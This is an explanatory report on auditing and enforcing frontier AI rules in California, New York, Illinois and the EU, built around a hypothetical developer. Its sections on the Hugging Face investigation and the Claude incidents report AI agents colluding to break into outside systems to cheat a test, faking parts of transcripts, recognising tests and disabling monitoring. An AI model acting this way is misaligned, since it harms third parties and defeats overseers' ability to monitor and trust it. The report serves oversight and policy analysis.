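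A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine records, although it had to act on evidence of a possible problem.

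PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, but an auditor assigned at random would probably also have missed the fraud if it had followed the same routine. The EU's later medical device rules require surprise visits at least once every five years.

Larkfield could deceive an auditor in much the same way by switching on the filter everywhere for the week of the audit. But surprise checks should be cheaper for AI than for implants, because the auditor could open an ordinary business account and send a test request on any day. That would catch a missing filter on a public service, but it wouldn't show how Larkfield uses the model inside the company, which is where an auditor most needs access to records and staff.

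### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with access only to a model's outputs can send it requests and read the answers. This can show that the model gives dangerous help, or that a particular service lets a dangerous request through. It usually can't show why the model refused a request or whether every customer gets the same safeguards. Some developers also let evaluators read the model's written reasoning, which may show that the model behaved well because it recognized a test.

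Access to a model's internals lets experts examine its calculations and retrain a copy. Larkfield's auditor could train a copy to stop refusing requests, then test how much information about viruses it can provide. The auditor could also look for internal signs that the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, though methods for interpreting those signs are still imperfect. Even complete access to the model wouldn't show that Larkfield had forgotten to connect the filter to one of its services.

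For that, the auditor needs access to company records and staff. Configuration files show where the filter runs, old test logs show which results the company left out, and engineers can explain what the documents leave unclear. Records also let an auditor compare a company's public claims with its private ones. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report from Anthropic. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices wouldn't withstand a developer that was trying to game the review.

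Assessors often combine these kinds of access. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible, but its evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR took no payment and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then edit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

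### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared safeguards. The evidence of the speedup is in the company's records and its employees' experience, so an evaluator can't find it by talking to the model.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked on the estimate for more than eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a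 speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

#### The redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

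These terms are much better than an unexplained redaction, because they tell readers that something important is missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that one benchmark index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed it. A second team might interpret the same evidence differently, but the redactions prevent other teams from examining it.

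The terms had improved over the year. Anthropic could veto the entire review that METR published on October 20, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report, though Anthropic made no redactions and they didn't change their conclusions. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic had announced an arrangement that gave six METR staff nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk team and left Anthropic no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

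#### The criticism of the August risk report

Access to private documents also let METR check a public claim by Anthropic. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. It also said that its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress, according to Benzinga (2026).

The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but that it also described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

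In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement wasn't necessarily false, since 1.97 is less than two, but it would have reassured readers more than the private version. No test of the model could have exposed that difference.

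METR had been even more critical earlier in the year. In a May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic still invited METR back, which is good evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access. However, Anthropic has publicly committed to outside assessment, and another company might react differently.

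### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how to cheat on the test.

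The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The messages showed how the agents had cooperated, but the investigators needed the reasoning, not just the outputs, to learn that agents had recognized the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

The investigators also found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. An auditor checking a capable agent therefore needs logs that the agent can't alter. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

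OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. Wijk and colleagues studied a period of less than three weeks and answered seven agreed questions. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so they couldn't judge whether the company had responded well. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report had more than 100. But OpenAI extended their stay from two days to six and gave them more transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the data.

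The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also acknowledged that concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and the admission makes them more credible, but it also shows that refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure, because evaluators would no longer depend on developers to invite them.

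### The developers' case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Details of a safeguard can help people defeat it, as with Larkfield's filter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. There is also a safety argument for keeping such information secret, because publishing an efficient training method could help competitors build dangerous models sooner.

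Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, then probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a serious breach could expose several rivals at once.

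Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An evaluator can also work in the developer's offices on the developer's computers, as METR's team at Anthropic does. Security concerns therefore justify controlling what an auditor takes away or publishes more than they justify limiting what the auditor sees.

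Someone other than the developer should also be able to decide whether a redaction is justified. On November 27, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic refused on December 4. The company's head of UK and Ireland explained in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the omitted information could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

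The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but asking for a confidential copy by December 11. It is reasonable to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure. A parliamentary committee may not be the safest place for a developer's most valuable secrets, but the same distinction would support giving the full report to a regulator with secure systems and technical staff.

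### Are there enough auditors?

There is no official register of organizations that assess frontier models, so it's hard to count how many could do this work. Few have done it with deep access to a leading developer. Besides METR, Anthropic uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irregular and the British and American governments also test models. The hundreds of companies in Britain's AI assurance market mostly do other work.

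METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks and covered one question. If Larkfield and nine other developers each needed a study of that size every year for each of the four main risks in the EU's Code, the total would be about 1,100 person-weeks a year, or roughly 24 people working full time. That isn't many people, but they would need rare skills that developers will also pay well for. They would also need to work much faster, because a developer may release several models in a year.

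METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its assessments and depends on donations. Donors might lose interest, and a few nonprofits can't audit a whole industry. Commercial auditors could grow faster if developers paid them, but that would bring back the conflict of interest unless the money went through a common fund like Gujarat's.

Developers do not pay government testers, but they can still withhold models from them. Britain's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before release, according to a government answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September.

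#### Do professional standards exist?

Some standards exist for auditors who check how a company manages AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Both standards cover management systems, not whether a virus filter is good enough. No generally recognized qualification exists for people who judge that.

Developers currently set some of the criteria for their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These conditions are sensible, but it's awkward for the company under review to decide who meets them.

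Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, doubts that the field is ready for formal auditing of the risk that humans lose control of AI. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model doesn't pose that risk. It has less force against a compliance audit, because an auditor can discover that Larkfield's filter isn't running without a complete science of AI risk.

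## Who enforces these rules, and what happens when a developer breaks them?

An auditor can report that Larkfield's filter isn't running, but it can't fine the company. In California, New York and Illinois, the state's Attorney General must sue to obtain a penalty. In the European Union, the European Commission can impose a fine itself, and for a big company the maximum fine is hundreds of times larger than California's. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission had announced a penalty under its rules for frontier models. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 1, 2027.

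### Enforcers and maximum penalties

| Place | Enforcer | Main powers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney General | Investigate and sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Attorney General; a state office registers developers and writes rules | Investigate and sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois | Attorney General | Investigate and sue, including over a missing yearly audit | A civil penalty |
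| European Union | The Commission, through its AI Office | Demand documents, test the model, order changes or withdrawal, and fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million in the EU. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, so it would have to prove about 600 violations to reach a similar sum, ignoring the exchange rate. For Larkfield, which has annual revenue of $2 billion, the EU maximum is about $60 million, while a $1 million fine equals a little over four hours of revenue.

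Earlier versions of the California and New York bills set higher maximum penalties. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million among the late changes to the bill. New York's legislature had passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million before Governor Hochul negotiated them down.

The California total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* ties the penalty to the severity of the violation but doesn't define what counts as one violation. If Larkfield's business service ran without its filter for 90 days, the Attorney General might allege one violation or 90. Courts have found large numbers of violations under another California law. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic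 mesh, at $1,250 for each of a very large number of communications.

#### What the AI Office can do before it fines anyone

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the office is meant to use in order:

1. It can require a developer to hand over documents, including its Model Report.
2. If the documents aren't enough, or the EU's panel of scientific advisers warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must give access, which can include source code.
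3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The office can hold a formal dialogue with the company before using the second or third power. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk during the third step, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

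Article 101 of the AI Act also applies its maximum fine of 3% of turnover to a developer that refuses to provide information or access. Christoph gives the maximum for these refusals as 1%, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers AI systems such as Larkfield's hiring tool and punishes misleading answers to national authorities and notified bodies.

California's law gives the Attorney General no equivalent of the second and third powers. Its penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, so an Attorney General who wants a court to order a developer to change how it works must rely on another law.

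### What an enforcer must prove

To win a penalty for a broken promise under SB 53, California's Attorney General must show that the company is a large frontier developer, that its framework contained the promise, and that the company didn't keep it. The Attorney General doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or that the company broke the promise on purpose. Even the first point could take some work to prove, because it depends partly on how much computing power the company used, which developers rarely publish.

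A false statement is harder to punish, because the law excuses one that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

To fine a developer in the EU, the Commission must show that the developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently", so an honest mistake is no defence if a careful developer would have avoided it. The Commission must also give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply, and the developer can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice.

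#### A skipped test

Suppose Larkfield is rushing to release an update. It has promised in its framework to run a virology test before every release, but a manager decides the update is too small to matter and skips the test. Larkfield then announces that it "evaluated this model under our framework" and repeats the previous version's 45% score.

Larkfield breached the framework by skipping the test. The announcement is a separate violation because Larkfield did not evaluate the new version as it had promised. The 45% score is accurate for the old model but misleading about the new one. Larkfield couldn't easily claim good faith, since the manager knew. The law might not require a transparency report for a minor update, but it bans false statements whether or not a report is due.

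A reader of the announcement could not discover any of this, but an engineer who expected to run the test would know immediately. An Illinois auditor might find out by asking for the test record of each release. The AI Office would have a good chance of finding out if Larkfield owed it a full report on the new version, because the Code of Practice requires random samples of a model's answers from each relevant evaluation. Larkfield would have no samples to send unless it passed off old ones as new, which could bring a separate fine.

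Now suppose Stonebridge skips the same test. The company promises in its framework only that it "considers relevant biological evaluations", so its manager can say it considered the test and decided against it. Stonebridge has probably kept its promise, and could probably announce truthfully that it followed its framework. California's best argument would be that the framework never met the law's requirements. The EU's AI Office would have an easier case, because the AI Act requires a developer to evaluate its model regardless of its framework.

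In a middle case, Larkfield would have promised the test before every "major" release, and the dispute would be about whether this release was major. The first public dispute over SB 53 was also about the wording of a commitment.

### The record under SB 53

#### The Midas Project's complaints

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

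OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for extended periods. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and its own experts had found no long-range autonomy, although it had no definitive way to measure that. A lawyer at Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

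A court would have to interpret the framework to settle who was right about the wording. But OpenAI clarified its unclear promise only when it needed the lenient reading, which made it look as if it had chosen that reading to suit the release. The Midas Project had a fair point that OpenAI should have settled the question earlier.

The second complaint, from September, is simpler. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI adopted a new framework in May, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full version of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.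 It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it makes under its framework, with their results, and the law counts loss of control as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI might have kept its promise to assign the tiers by doing so privately, but that wouldn't fully answer the complaint. This complaint looks stronger than the first, and anyone can check it by comparing two public documents.

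The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It hasn't announced a penalty over either complaint.

#### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

The response was much stronger after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test in July 2026. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reports that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

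California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from his office accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missing signs that agents had already escaped, and breaking its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

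OpenAI's spokesperson said California's lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. These laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models and give up profits, which SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for, but the fines are smaller. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so the total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents once. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer.

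Other states have acted without a frontier AI law. In a letter of August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, stop certain hacking tests and leave whistleblowers alone. They cited consumer protection and privacy laws. MLex (2026) reports that Alabama then issued its own subpoena. It also quotes the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend, who said that transparency should ideally come before a serious incident, not "after the fact". The US Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly investigating several developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

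Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties, but some, like Bonta, are trying to use the Unfair Competition Law. In November, four nonprofits including Public Citizen filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want court orders, not money. Private plaintiffs normally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, which could be a serious obstacle for groups worried mainly about future disasters.

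### Did the Claude incidents have to be reported?

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

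California probably didn't require a report on those facts. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an incident that causes no death, injury or massive damage is reportable only if it involves deception of the developer. The break-ins caused no such harm, and Anthropic found no concealment.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the answer there would have been the same if their laws had been in force.

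KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* makes a similar point about the Hugging Face attack, but overstates the law's exclusion by describing it as expressly covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers only deception during a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. If agents deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring during the hacking test, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had to report it.

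This could matter for another of Bonta's allegations. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October statement that agents used inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI's duty to report this under the law depends on whether the agents used deception and how much danger resulted. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

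The EU's Code of Practice is the most likely of these regimes to have required a report. Its rule on serious cybersecurity breaches could cover a break-in at an outside company even if nobody was hurt. Anthropic could still argue that a particular breach wasn't serious, or that the model involved wasn't yet on the EU market.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by having SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of such monitoring could shield OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the safeguards might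 also be necessary. If California kept the $500 million revenue threshold, the smallest rivals would be exempt, which would mostly resolve the concern about competition.

### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office has been able to use its formal powers since August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, the office said in published answers that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues," in which officials raise concerns and the company answers them. The office said these dialogues might intensify after August and that it could use its formal powers if they failed. Its best-known action so far is asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their hacking incidents.

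Four months without a fine from the AI Office is not surprising. Christoph compares the office with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but the Commission did not issue its first fine under that law, €120 million against X, until December 2025. Christoph thinks the early proceedings still changed how platforms behaved, because platforms could see that the Commission was willing to investigate.

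However, the platform team had more staff and years of experience with competition law. The AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk is small, and its work is growing because the AI Omnibus also made the office responsible for many AI systems that companies build on their own models. Christoph cites a report in which the research group Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

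Staffing matters more in the EU than in California because so little of the evidence in the EU is public. An official with time to read Larkfield's Model Report closely might find a contradiction about the filter in an afternoon, but an understaffed unit might never read the relevant page.

### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has tried mandatory AI audits on a small scale. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

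For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers that posted neither weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used a covered tool. Each employer decides whether its software influences decisions enough to be covered, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

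The city wasn't checking closely either. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) examined enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mostly on complaints and received two in that time. State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% were misrouted. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

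Fines are also low, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. But higher fines wouldn't have helped much while the department was missing most of the possible violations in front of it. Rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain, and Larkfield's business customers couldn't easily notice a missing virus filter.

Illinois should be better at catching developers that don't publish an audit. It has only a few large frontier developers to supervise, and each must file a disclosure statement, so officials can list them and check who has published one. A developer also can't exempt itself by deciding that its model has little influence. But the Illinois law doesn't require officials to repeat any of an auditor's work, and the second review of those 32 companies is good evidence that it should.

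### Protection for whistleblowers

The engineer who knows about Larkfield's skipped test is probably the state's best source. California's SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees who make an honest mistake are still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

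If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A company that loses may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, since the legislature removed contractors from the bill. It applies only to reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. A Larkfield engineer who told a journalist, or an outside evaluator such as METR, would have to look for protection elsewhere.

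The second limit matters in light of a dispute at OpenAI. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR took place, and said talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

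Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can raise a real concern and still share something without permission, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. But if an employee's job includes talking to an outside evaluator, a law that protects only reports to officials and managers leaves out what may be the most useful conversations. California could extend protection to reports made to evaluators that the developer has already approved, who are bound to keep secrets anyway.

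Illinois will have its own whistleblower rules from January 2027. New York's RAISE Act leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general labor law, which covers reports to supervisors and public bodies. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and protects contractors as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. The AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025.

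### Could a court strike down the disclosure rules?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to silence people or make them speak, and it protects companies too. Courts usually allow a law that makes a business state plain facts about its product, such as a list of ingredients. They are much stricter when a law makes a business give an opinion on a controversial subject.

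Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show the legal risk to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a rule that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online services assess whether they might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces developers to give an opinion on whether their models might cause a catastrophe, a question on which experts strongly disagree.

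California has a good reply. The rules in those cases concerned which speech was harmful, while SB 53 concerns weapons, hacking and loss of control. A score on a virology test is a fact about a product. The developer also writes its own framework, so the state doesn't dictate its opinions. The summary of a risk assessment is easier to challenge than the score, because it includes a judgement about what the score means. Sending that judgement to officials in confidence might not solve the problem, since the assessments in *NetChoice* were confidential too.

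In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued over a related California law, which makes developers publish information about their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

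The ban on false statements is the part of SB 53 most likely to survive a constitutional challenge. Larkfield might persuade a judge that the state can't make it publish an opinion about its model, but it has no constitutional right to falsely tell customers that it ran a test.
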